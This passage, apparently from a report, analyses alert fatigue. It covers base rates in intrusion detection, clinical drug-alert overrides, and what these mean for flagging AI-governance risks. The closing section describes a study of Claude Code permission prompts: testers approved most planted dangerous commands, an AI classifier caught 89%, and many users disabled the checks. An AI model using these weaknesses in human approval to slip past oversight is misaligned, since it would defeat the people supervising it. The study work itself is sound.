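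Even so, 54 minutes is a short time to spend catching a serious risk. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on the time people save when AI drafts their work, uses figures of three minutes for each item checked and ten hours lost for each error missed. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it is worth doing once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. By the same figures, a flag that takes three minutes to read would be worth reading if it had a 0.5% chance of being right, and the generic flag has a 5.6% chance.

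Ignoring generic flags is rational when reviewers are short of time and have a better use for it. A reviewer finds about six material risks in an hour spent on specific flags, and about one in an hour spent on generic flags. If the risks are equally serious, a reviewer with only a few hours should therefore finish the specific flags first, and may never get to the generic ones. But a generic flag for a risk that could kill someone may deserve to come before a specific flag for one that could annoy a few customers, because catching it matters much more.

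Reviewers can behave as if they had done this arithmetic even when they haven't. Botzer and colleagues note that people in the laboratory respond more slowly and less often to alarms with a low predictive value. But if the specific flags look identical to the generic ones on the page, reviewers can't skip only the poor ones. Once they have learned that most flags are false alarms, they may skip the 40 good ones too.

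A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of fatigue. A reviewer who dismisses 95% of generic flags may be exhausted, or may know that 94% of them are false alarms. Fewer hours or more breaks might help the exhausted reviewer, but the one who is making a sensible choice would start reading the flags again only if the flagging rules improved.

### Axelsson and the rarity of attacks

Computer security is an example where the danger is much rarer. Intrusion detection software scans records of network activity and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, one security officer, and a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day affect ten records each, so only 2 in 100,000 records relate to an attack.

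He grouped the records in tens, giving 100,000 events a day, and worked out how often an alarm would be right:

| Share of intrusions detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Because attacks are rare, a detector that finds every one and wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand still produces alarms that are 98% false. Missing 30% of attacks would affect that percentage much less than the rate of false flags does. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that people should judge the number of false alarms against the number of attacks they expect. The base-rate fallacy in his title is the mistake of taking an alarm at face value while overlooking how rare the danger is.

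Axelsson also believed that a security officer who received poor alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. This was a conjecture based on research in power stations and other plants, because he knew of no experiments on the question in computer security. He also described his base rate as subjective.

Later figures support the same conclusion. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. They describe analysts who cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, or relying too heavily on the software's severity scores, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can exploit.

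Axelsson's third detector has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, but only 2% of its alarms are correct. The generic rule has a ratio of 1.125, and 5.6% of its flags are correct, only because the assumed base rate is 2,500 times as high. This is encouraging for AI governance, because someone writing rules could raise the share of correct flags from 5.6% to 29.6% by asking two or three better questions, while security engineers need extraordinarily good detectors to get useful alarms. But some AI risks may be as rare as Axelsson's intrusions, and for those even the specific rule would produce almost nothing but false alarms.

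### The missing record of material risks

AI governance has no agreed record of which risks turned out to be material, so nobody can calculate the true hit and false-alarm rates of its rules. Medicine has imperfect but workable standards. A pathologist can examine tissue after surgery, and a patient who stays well for years probably did not have cancer. An organisation reviewing AI systems mostly has to rely on its own reviewers' decisions, which are part of what it wants to test. Swets and colleagues warn against using a test's results to help decide the truth, because those results then count as evidence of the test's accuracy.

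Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem, because acting on a correct flag can prevent the incident. If a prompt injection flag leads the retailer to limit the assistant's access to order histories, no attack succeeds, and the flag later looks like a false alarm. Misses are even harder to count, because reviewers have little reason to recheck a system with no flag. A panel could estimate the specific rule's predictive value by examining a sample of its flags. To estimate the hit rate, the panel would also have to examine unflagged systems, and it would find only about one miss for every 87 it examined.

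The theory also assumes that each risk is either material or not. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) object in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* that many real signals are matters of degree and vary with context. In the table above, a prompt injection risk that calls for one extra line in the assistant's instructions would count as one hit, and so would one that should stop the project.

The harm from false alarms and missed cases is just as hard to agree on. Swets and colleagues point out that no court has said how many harmless people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one who turns violent. They also cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS testing centres, in which a quarter would raise the subject of reduced life expectancy once the probability of infection passed 15%, while half would wait until it reached 95%. Managers in a bank's legal and product teams might disagree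 as much about how serious a missed AI risk would be.

Calculating an upper limit on how often a flag is right requires no record of outcomes and no agreement on costs. The organisation described earlier reviews 200 systems a year, and its rule flags the 180 that use personal data. If one of the 19 risks on its list is material in 10 of the 200 systems, at most 10 of the 180 flags for that risk can be right, or 5.6%. The administrator could not exceed that figure by choosing the risks on the list more carefully, because a rule that flags nine systems in ten can do little to distinguish those where the risk is material from the rest.

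## Are clinicians wrong to override most alerts?

Hospitals can check their alerts against patients' charts, which show what the doctor ordered, what the patient received and often what happened next. AI governance has no equivalent record. Researchers have used charts for more than two decades to judge whether doctors were right to dismiss a warning, and the answer varies greatly by type of alert.

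### What a drug alert looks like

A doctor enters an order for a drug on a computer. Software compares the order with a database of known dangers and with the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe three triggers for allergy alerts at a 1,306-bed university hospital in Birmingham, Alabama:

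- The drug is itself on the patient's allergy list, such as penicillin for someone with a penicillin allergy.
- The drug belongs to the same class as one on the list, such as codeine for someone with a morphine allergy.
- The drug belongs to the same broad allergen group, such as furosemide, a diuretic, for someone with an allergy to the antibiotic Bactrim.

The alert halts the order until the doctor either accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason from a list. Doctors in Birmingham most often picked "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (43% of overrides) or "Chart Review: No action" (29%).

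In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied a less intrusive kind of alert in a Seoul emergency department. The warning appears as text before the doctor confirms the order, and the doctor can carry on without responding to it.

An override is an order that goes ahead unchanged after an alert, and computer logs can miss some of them. The Seoul team had earlier used the log alone and found an override rate of 61.9%. When they read the charts, they found that many doctors had dropped an order after the alert and then entered it again. They now counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, and the rate in their new sample was 92.9%. Part of the increase came from sampling alerts that doctors often override, and the hospital had also changed its drug database. But of the 182 alerts in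 the sample that the log recorded as followed, doctors had overridden at least 155.

### Override rates from 49% to 99%

The best-known range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Van der Sijs's 2009 thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gives a fuller account and includes one exception, a hospital where doctors overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose alerts. The thesis began with complaints from doctors in Rotterdam, who told van der Sijs, then managing their hospital's new ordering system, that it raised too many useless alerts and that they often dismissed them unread.

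Two recent override rates are above the old range. The Birmingham hospital's system raised 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and doctors and other prescribers overrode all but 1,074 of them (98.9%). Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, report that a hospital in Hamilton, Canada, showed its staff 850,672 medication alerts in the same year, more than 2,300 a day, and that staff overrode 98%. Pharmacists saw the largest share of the Canadian alerts, ahead of junior and senior doctors, so the 98% doesn't describe prescribers alone. A pharmacist who dismisses an alert may know that the prescriber has already considered the problem. Schneider and colleagues were testing whether the hospital's records were good enough for research, and did not assess how many of the overrides were right.

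The hospitals, kinds of alert and counting methods behind these rates all differ, so the rates don't show that clinicians in general have become less careful since 2006. Comparisons within the same institutions show smaller changes. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of two medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

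### How often clinicians were right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Researchers in those studies typically drew up criteria for overriding each type of alert from guidelines, earlier studies and the experience of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Reviewers then read the patient's chart and decided whether the override met the criteria. Dismissing a dose alert could be appropriate, for example, if the patient had already tolerated that dose.

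The overall share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies. By alert type, it ranged from 63% to 100% for allergies and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions.

One outpatient study in the review had these results for four types of alert:

| Subject of the alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
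|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Replacement from the approved drug list | 85.0% | 57% |

An override rate alone can't show whether clinicians are being inattentive or using good judgement. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost exactly the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A manager who saw only the override rates would have thought that both types had the same problem, when the allergy alerts needed better rules and the kidney alerts needed more attention from clinicians.

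A high override rate does not show that a clinician is careless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The study randomly sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Even in this group, 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate. But some of the other 158 involved drug combinations that put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger in the nervous system.

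Reviewers who judge whether overrides were justified may also be too generous. Many accept the clinician's stated reason if it is medically plausible, and one of the most common reasons is "will monitor". Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that these doctors had monitored the patient, or even that they knew of the danger. Doctors in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default one. A study that relies on those reasons will count some automatic overrides as considered decisions.

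An alert can also be correct without justifying a change of treatment. In one primary care study that van der Sijs cites, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the decisions to override a valid alert. The drug may be the only good option, or its benefits may outweigh the danger. Van der Sijs therefore distinguishes appropriate alerts, which are true of the patient, from useful ones. Generic risks on a governance list can likewise be true without being useful.

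### When nearly every alert is irrelevant

Park and colleagues judged the alerts as well as the doctors' responses, which few others had done. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from the Seoul emergency department. An alert counted as relevant if it suited the patient's condition and actually helped the doctor with the prescription. Here are the results:

| | Right response | Wrong response | Undecided |
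|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant. The doctors responded correctly to 353 alerts (92.4%), but a doctor who ignored every alert would have been correct on 354 (92.7%). The overall score is therefore not strong evidence that the doctors judged the alerts well, and they responded incorrectly to more than half of the relevant ones.

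This is the base-rate problem again. Safety depends on how doctors handle the relevant alerts, and they handled 13 of the 28 correctly.

The 8 wrong responses to irrelevant alerts illustrate how obeying a warning can also do harm. Van der Sijs notes that a doctor who cancels or changes a good order because of an alert has made a medication error too.

The Seoul figures have some large caveats. The researchers deliberately chose 20 medication alerts that doctors often override, expecting them to be less relevant, so 7.3% is not the rate for the whole hospital. They also left out drug interactions. The three reviewers often disagreed about the doctors' responses, with a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when almost every case gets the same answer, as here, but the studies in Poly and colleagues' review reported values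 of 0.79 to 0.97.

### Harm after an override

Only five of those 23 studies looked at what happened to patients afterwards. The most detailed results come from intensive care, where researchers counted definite and possible adverse drug events (injuries from a drug). They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After they adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of an event were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate.

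The gap also appeared within individual alert types. Wrong overrides of kidney alerts led to 30.8 events per 100, compared with none after right ones. The figures were 11.5 and 0.6 for allergy alerts, and much closer for dose alerts, at 17.6 and 11.1.

The reviewers' judgements picked out the more dangerous overrides, which is some evidence that "appropriate" measures something real. But the study can't show that following the alerts would have prevented the injuries, because very sick patients can deteriorate for many reasons.

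Much of the harm can still follow overrides that were right, because there are so many of them. Suppose that 80 of every 100 overrides are right and 20 are wrong, and that the overall injury rate for each group stays the same. About 2.2 injuries would follow the right overrides and 3.3 the wrong ones, so two-fifths of the injuries would come after overrides that reviewers judged right. Some of these injuries are harms that come with a treatment the patient needed.

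Earlier studies found little preventable harm. In the three that van der Sijs cites, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Researchers assessed preventability in two of them, and found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides in one and after none in the other. The study with no preventable events covered allergy alerts, and 19 of its 320 overrides led to an adverse event. Légat and colleagues explain that its reviewers considered none of the 19 preventable because the overrides had been clinically justified. In another review, Poly and colleagues interpret the study differently, listing it among those that link inappropriate overrides to greater harm.

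### Drugs the patient had already taken

Reading charts one by one would be too slow for 101,492 alerts, so Masud and colleagues looked for a sign of false alarms that a computer could find automatically. They searched the hospital's records for earlier times the patient had received the same drug. If a patient has taken codeine safely, an old reaction to morphine is unlikely to justify a warning about codeine.

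They found that:

- In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the drug before.
- In 52%, the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy.
- In 56%, the patient received it again under a later order.

Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts safely. The lower figure is more convincing because, if a patient received a drug only before the allergy was recorded, that dose may have caused the reaction.

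Even the 52% assumes that patients tolerated the drug, because the records show that staff gave it but the study did not check how patients reacted. Many of these patients presumably got the drug because an earlier doctor overrode the same alert, so a run of careless overrides would make the next alert look like a false alarm. Poly and colleagues describe a patient who developed a rash after a doctor overrode an alert for the antibiotic vancomycin on the grounds that the patient had tolerated it before.

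Other features of the alerts suggest that most were false alarms. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. Nausea and vomiting, which are usually side effects rather than allergies, were among the most common recorded reactions. Allergy lists are also hard to correct. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose charts listed a penicillin allergy despite a negative skin test. Of 55 who returned within a year, 20 had the allergy put back on their record without good reason.

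The many false alarms make the doctors' overrides look easier to defend than they are. If the doctors were weighing each alert, they should have overridden a noticeably smaller share of those about drugs the patient had never received. But they overrode 98.8% of those and 98.9% of alerts about drugs the patient had already received. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, compared with 98.9% of the rest.

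Masud and colleagues accept that "automatism", or dismissing interruptions out of habit, could explain this. The alternative is that nearly all the alerts were false, including those about new drugs and severe reactions, so careful doctors would have dismissed almost all of them too. Both explanations could be true, because a doctor acting from habit can be right 98 times in 100 and still miss the two alerts that mattered.

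### A narrow alert that doctors often accept

Doctors respond very differently to an alert at Sanford Health, an American hospital group. The alert concerns CYP2C9, a gene that affects how quickly the body breaks down ibuprofen and several related painkillers. In people with certain variants, these drugs can build up and increase the risk of side effects. The alert appears only if a genetic test has found such a variant and the doctor orders one of five painkillers. It explains the problem, removes the drug from the order by default and offers naproxen instead.

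*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examined every response to these alerts from May 2020 to December 2024. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 62.6%. The yearly acceptance rates were 60%, 64%, 66%, 62% and 60%, with no sign of a steady decline.

Acceptance depended strongly on the patient's history:

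| Patient's earlier use of these painkillers | Alerts that doctors accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 96.1% |
| Last prescription more than 409 days earlier | 70.8% |
| Last prescription less than 409 days earlier | 25.1% |

The researchers chose the 409-day dividing line after looking at the data, so the exact number matters little. But habit does not easily explain the pattern, because a doctor who dismissed alerts without reading them would dismiss them equally often for every patient. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports the same tendency for drug interactions. The odds that a clinician would accept an alert were 0.03 times as high if the patient had received the drug before as if they had not.

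Doctors who considered the patient's history weren't necessarily right to override alerts. An allergic reaction usually appears soon after a dose, so earlier use without trouble is fairly good evidence of safety. But one of the painkillers' main dangers is bleeding in the stomach or upper gut after long use at high doses, so someone who has taken them for a year without trouble may be closer to harm than a new patient. Massmann and colleagues did not measure injuries or judge whether each override was appropriate.

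"Accepted" also covers a lower dose, a different painkiller or no painkiller at all. Some doctors ordered an opioid from a standard set of drugs and would probably have done so without the alert. Guidelines recommend a dose change for most patients with the milder form of the variant, but only 2.6% of all responses were dose changes. Removing the drug by default makes acceptance the easier choice, whereas the Birmingham alert leaves the decision to the doctor.

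The Sanford alert's precision, its rarity and the default could each have raised its acceptance rate, and comparing two health systems can't show how much each contributed. The alert uses a test result for the individual patient, while most of the Birmingham alerts rely on broad families of drugs. It is also much rarer: Sanford's doctors together received about 42 of these alerts a month, while the Birmingham hospital averaged nearly 8,500 allergy alerts a month.

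### What carries over to AI governance

Governance reviewers have more time than doctors, who often have only seconds to deal with an alert in the middle of another task. Reading flags is the reviewer's task, and a reviewer can spend minutes on one, or send a question to the system's owner and wait for a reply. Time pressure is therefore a weaker excuse for a careless override in governance, at least until the lists grow as long as the earlier figures suggest they might.

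Doctors see the patient and often have information that the software lacks, for example that the patient has taken the drug for years. Many of their overrides are right for that reason. The governance reviewer may have only the owner's answers, which the rule has already used. A finding that most allergy overrides were appropriate is therefore no reason to assume that most dismissals of risk flags are too. For that to be likely, the reviewer would need another source of information about the system, such as a test result, a contract or a conversation with the people who built it.

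The reviewer also rarely learns the outcome. A rash after a dose of penicillin goes into the chart, and the doctor may see it the same day. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects some applicants, they may never find out that software was involved, and the reviewer who dismissed the bias flag a year earlier won't hear about the rejections.

This makes it risky to copy the Birmingham method directly. The obvious equivalent would be to suppress a flag if the organisation has already run the same system for a year without an incident. That might be reasonable for downtime, which everybody notices. But bias or a slow leak of personal data can go unnoticed for a year, as can the harm from painkillers, and an earlier approval shows only that somebody overrode the flag before.

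## Do people attend less as alerts accumulate?

To tell whether attention has fallen, researchers need to compare how clinicians respond now with how they responded when they had seen fewer alerts. Much of the literature doesn't make that comparison. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, so it could not be used to test whether more alerts cause more fatigue. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

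Such a fall could have at least two causes, and Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate them in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is cognitive overload, where people receive too much information at once and lack the time or mental capacity to pick out what matters. Another is desensitisation, where people respond well to a new alert but less well as they get used to it.

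A governance reviewer could suffer from both overload and desensitisation. Overload would affect someone reading a list of 19 flags on their first day in the job. Desensitisation would make the hundredth flag for model drift easier to dismiss than the first, even if it arrived alone. An organisation can relieve overload by removing uninformative alerts or simplifying the work, and it can address desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

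### 1.6 million alerts in New York

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed them 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccines or blood tests for people with diabetes, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A clinician accepted a reminder by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders.

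To test for overload, the team calculated how many reminders each clinician received per visit and what share were repeats, meaning the clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year. There were more than a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so the team treated repeats as a rough sign that an alert offered little new information. They also used each clinician's number of visits to measure workload.

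| Measure, with its median | Reminders accepted by clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit (3.2) | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats (26.2%) | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Visits per year (1,357) | 20.6% | 21.8% |

After adjustment for the other factors, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative falls, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and just under 10% with two more. The number of visits made no difference, so being busy alone did not seem to make clinicians less responsive.

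One result doesn't fit the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, and their acceptance rate was 91% higher for each extra drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as how many patients were taking several drugs.

To test for desensitisation, the study followed six reminders that were introduced while it was under way and ran for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, the 2012 flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and those who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

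Six reminders is a small sample, and it can show only whether a new reminder loses its own effect over time. The typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. If that volume had dulled clinicians' response to alerts in general, they would have responded poorly to a new reminder from its first day, and the graph of their responses to it would have been flat.

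### Why these figures can't prove cause

The drug alerts were almost useless for testing either explanation, because clinicians accepted only about 0.3% of them. At that rate, the median clinician, who received 966 a year, accepted about three. The team estimated that acceptance fell 16% for each five-percentage-point rise in repeats. That effect is at least as large as the one for reminders, but it would only reduce three acceptances to two and a half, a change too small for the data to distinguish from chance.

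This is a floor effect, meaning that a rate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. The same problem affects the data from the Birmingham hospital, where doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts. Even if their attention declined further, the override rate would hardly rise.

The reminder data have no floor effect, but they can't prove cause either, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians different numbers of reminders. Sicker patients trigger more reminders and also leave clinicians less time to deal with each one.

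Low acceptance may instead be what causes more repeats and longer lists. Giving a patient the flu vaccine presumably stops that reminder from returning, but a clinician who dismisses it may see it again at the next visit. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 51.9% after accepting it. That could be habit, or they could have had a good reason for the first override that still applied. Ancker and colleagues didn't review whether individual overrides were right.

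### Three months of alerts against three in one visit

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) keeps the alert the same and examines what else the doctor had seen. At UCLA Health in Los Angeles, an alert appeared when a patient's answers to a questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. It didn't interrupt the doctor, who could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening further guidance, or recording that the patient was in treatment, had a referral or had refused help. The study covers 55,649 visits to 418 physicians between September 2017 and February 2021.

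The team compared the effect of other alerts in the same visit, which is closer to overload, with the effect of all the alerts that the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. They left medication alerts out of both counts. The adjusted chances of a response were:

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Chance of a response | Other alerts in the same visit | Chance of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
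| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% | None | 35.2% |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% | 1 | 30.8% |
| 334 to 720 | 31.5% | 2 | 30.6% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% | 3 or more | 29.7% |

Physicians' recent exposure to alerts mattered much more than competing alerts in the same visit. The most exposed group was about half as likely to respond as the least exposed group, while three or more competing alerts lowered the chance of a response by only five or six percentage points. Competing alerts made a clear difference only for physicians in the two middle exposure groups. The most exposed physicians responded so seldom that their response rate may have had little room to fall.

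The timing is consistent with attention declining as alerts accumulate. Physicians responded to 50–60% of the depression alerts each month until June 2019, when the average number of other alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Their response rate fell gradually over the following months as their 90-day alert totals rose. The decline began before a major software upgrade that November and the Covid shutdown the next March.

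The statistical model doesn't include the date. Exposure rose during the same months in which responses fell, so the estimated effect of exposure could include the effect of anything else that changed after June 2019. The team found similar results when they allowed for fixed differences between physicians, which makes it unlikely that a few unresponsive people explain the pattern, but that check doesn't account for changes over time.

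A missing response also doesn't mean that the patient went without care. Psychiatrists responded to only 7.8% of the alerts, compared with 35.2% for internal medicine specialists, probably because they were already treating the patients for depression.

The results from Los Angeles and New York are hard to reconcile. In both studies, clinicians responded less where there were more alerts, but the results conflict on whether alerts per visit or total exposure matters more. Total exposure is the number of visits multiplied by the number of alerts per visit. If it wears down attention, clinicians with more visits should respond less, but Ancker and colleagues found no such effect.

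### One alert over 36 weeks

The clearest decline over time is in physicians' responses to an alert that asked them to consider patients for a clinical trial. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, recorded the responses of 178 physicians for 36 weeks. The physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first and to about 35% at the end.

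Sources disagree about the speed of the decline. Embi and Leonard's abstract puts it at 2.7% for each "time period". Ancker and colleagues cite it as 2.7% a week, while Health Data Management's *Study*, a trade-press report on the research, puts it at 2.7% every two weeks. Two weeks fits the other figures better:

- At 2.7% every two weeks, a response rate of 50% falls to 50% × 0.973¹⁸ = 31% after 36 weeks.
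- At 2.7% every week, it falls to 50% × 0.973³⁶ = 19%.

The abstract says that responses were still in the 30–40% range at the end, which rules out 19%.

Referrals to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%, faster than responses did, according to Health Data Management. Doctors were still answering many of the alerts, so an organisation that counted only answers would have underestimated the decline. Lost attention may not explain all of it, because doctors may have run out of suitable patients or already asked the willing ones.

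The study randomised who received the alerts, but no group received the same alert for the first time in week 36, so the randomisation provides no comparison for the trend. A trial alert is also a request to help with research, which is easier for a doctor to ignore than a warning about the patient's safety.

### Studies that found no link with volume

If large numbers of alerts wear people down, override rates should be higher where there are more alerts. Van der Sijs and her co-authors compared six studies and found no relationship between the share of orders that triggered an alert and the share of alerts that clinicians overrode, but they warned that six studies might be too few to reveal one. One paper they reviewed described a hospital where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% in five years, but worse alerts could explain that rise as easily as tired doctors.

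*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) compared physicians within one teaching hospital system. Over four days, 461 physicians received 2,455 drug alerts and overrode 93% of them. The number of alerts a physician received explained only 3% of the variation in override rates, a relationship that was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that alert fatigue "does not seem to contribute".

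That conclusion is too strong for the data. The physicians received an average of 1.3 alerts a day, or about five each over the four-day study, so a single decision could move one physician's override rate by 20 percentage points. A study that short also can't show the effect of months of exposure. And because physicians overrode 93% of alerts overall, there was little room for the busiest ones to override more.

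In contrast, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found higher override rates among prescribers who received more kidney alerts. Over three years, the 40 of 584 prescribers who had more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode an average of 70%. Kidney alerts alone could hardly have exhausted those 40 prescribers, who received almost half of the 4,120 alerts, or roughly 50 each, which is between one and two a month. They may have overridden more because they saw different kinds of patients, or because they renewed the same prescriptions and overrode the same alert each time.

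A better test is to remove some alerts and see whether people respond more often to the rest. A Baltimore hospital did this in January 2014, hoping staff would accept more of its duplicate-drug and allergy alerts. It switched off alerts for less severe drug interactions, which cut the share of medication orders with any alert from 25.6% to 16.0%. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

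These two comparisons cover only orders that triggered a single alert. They are evidence that a lighter daily load did not restore attention within five months, but they can't show whether staff coped better with orders that had previously triggered several alerts at once.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Hospital records seldom show which alerts deserved attention. Researchers can know this in advance if they plant a warning sign that everyone should notice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a prompt before running a command, and the user approves or refuses.

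A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, which uses an AI classifier to block risky actions, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

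| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they did worst where a second opinion would have helped most. As Sorkin and Woods point out about correlated detectors, a person adds little to a machine if both miss the same things.

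In the same study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Yet 83% of testers approved the command even near the start, so most of the failure can't be due to the number of prompts in that session. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, and others may not have recognised the danger.

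Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, or how many testers saw it late. If it appeared later for testers who worked through prompts quickly, part of the drop could be due to differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

Other features of the test make it hard to apply the 13.6% elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own code, so a ruined project would not have hurt them, and they may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Developers protecting their own files might be more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The comparison also leaves out the check's false alarms.

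Anthropic's data come from ordinary use, so they are less affected by the problem of artificial tasks. Users approved 97% of command prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they weren't agreeing to everything out of habit.

A plan usually covers more work than a single command, and the user can disagree with it as a matter of taste, whereas most commands are routine and safe. The 97% may therefore include many correct decisions. Anthropic says only that the figure "suggests" reflexive clicking.

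Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point stopped prompts from appearing, either by turning off permission checks or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An override rate would leave out these suppressed prompts because it counts only prompts that appeared.

### When the thing to find is rare

Rarity alone could explain some of the missed commands. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

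Psychologists then argued about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers take back an answer they had just given, and the extra misses largely disappeared. This suggests that people had got used to pressing the key for "absent" and pressed it too soon. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009) that being able to correct an answer did not remove the problem in harder searches.

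In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attributed people's tendency to miss rare targets to a shift in threshold. When tools were rare, people could tell them from other objects as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence to answer "present". Some shift like this is sensible when targets are rarer, but a screener looking for weapons in suitcases needs to miss very few.

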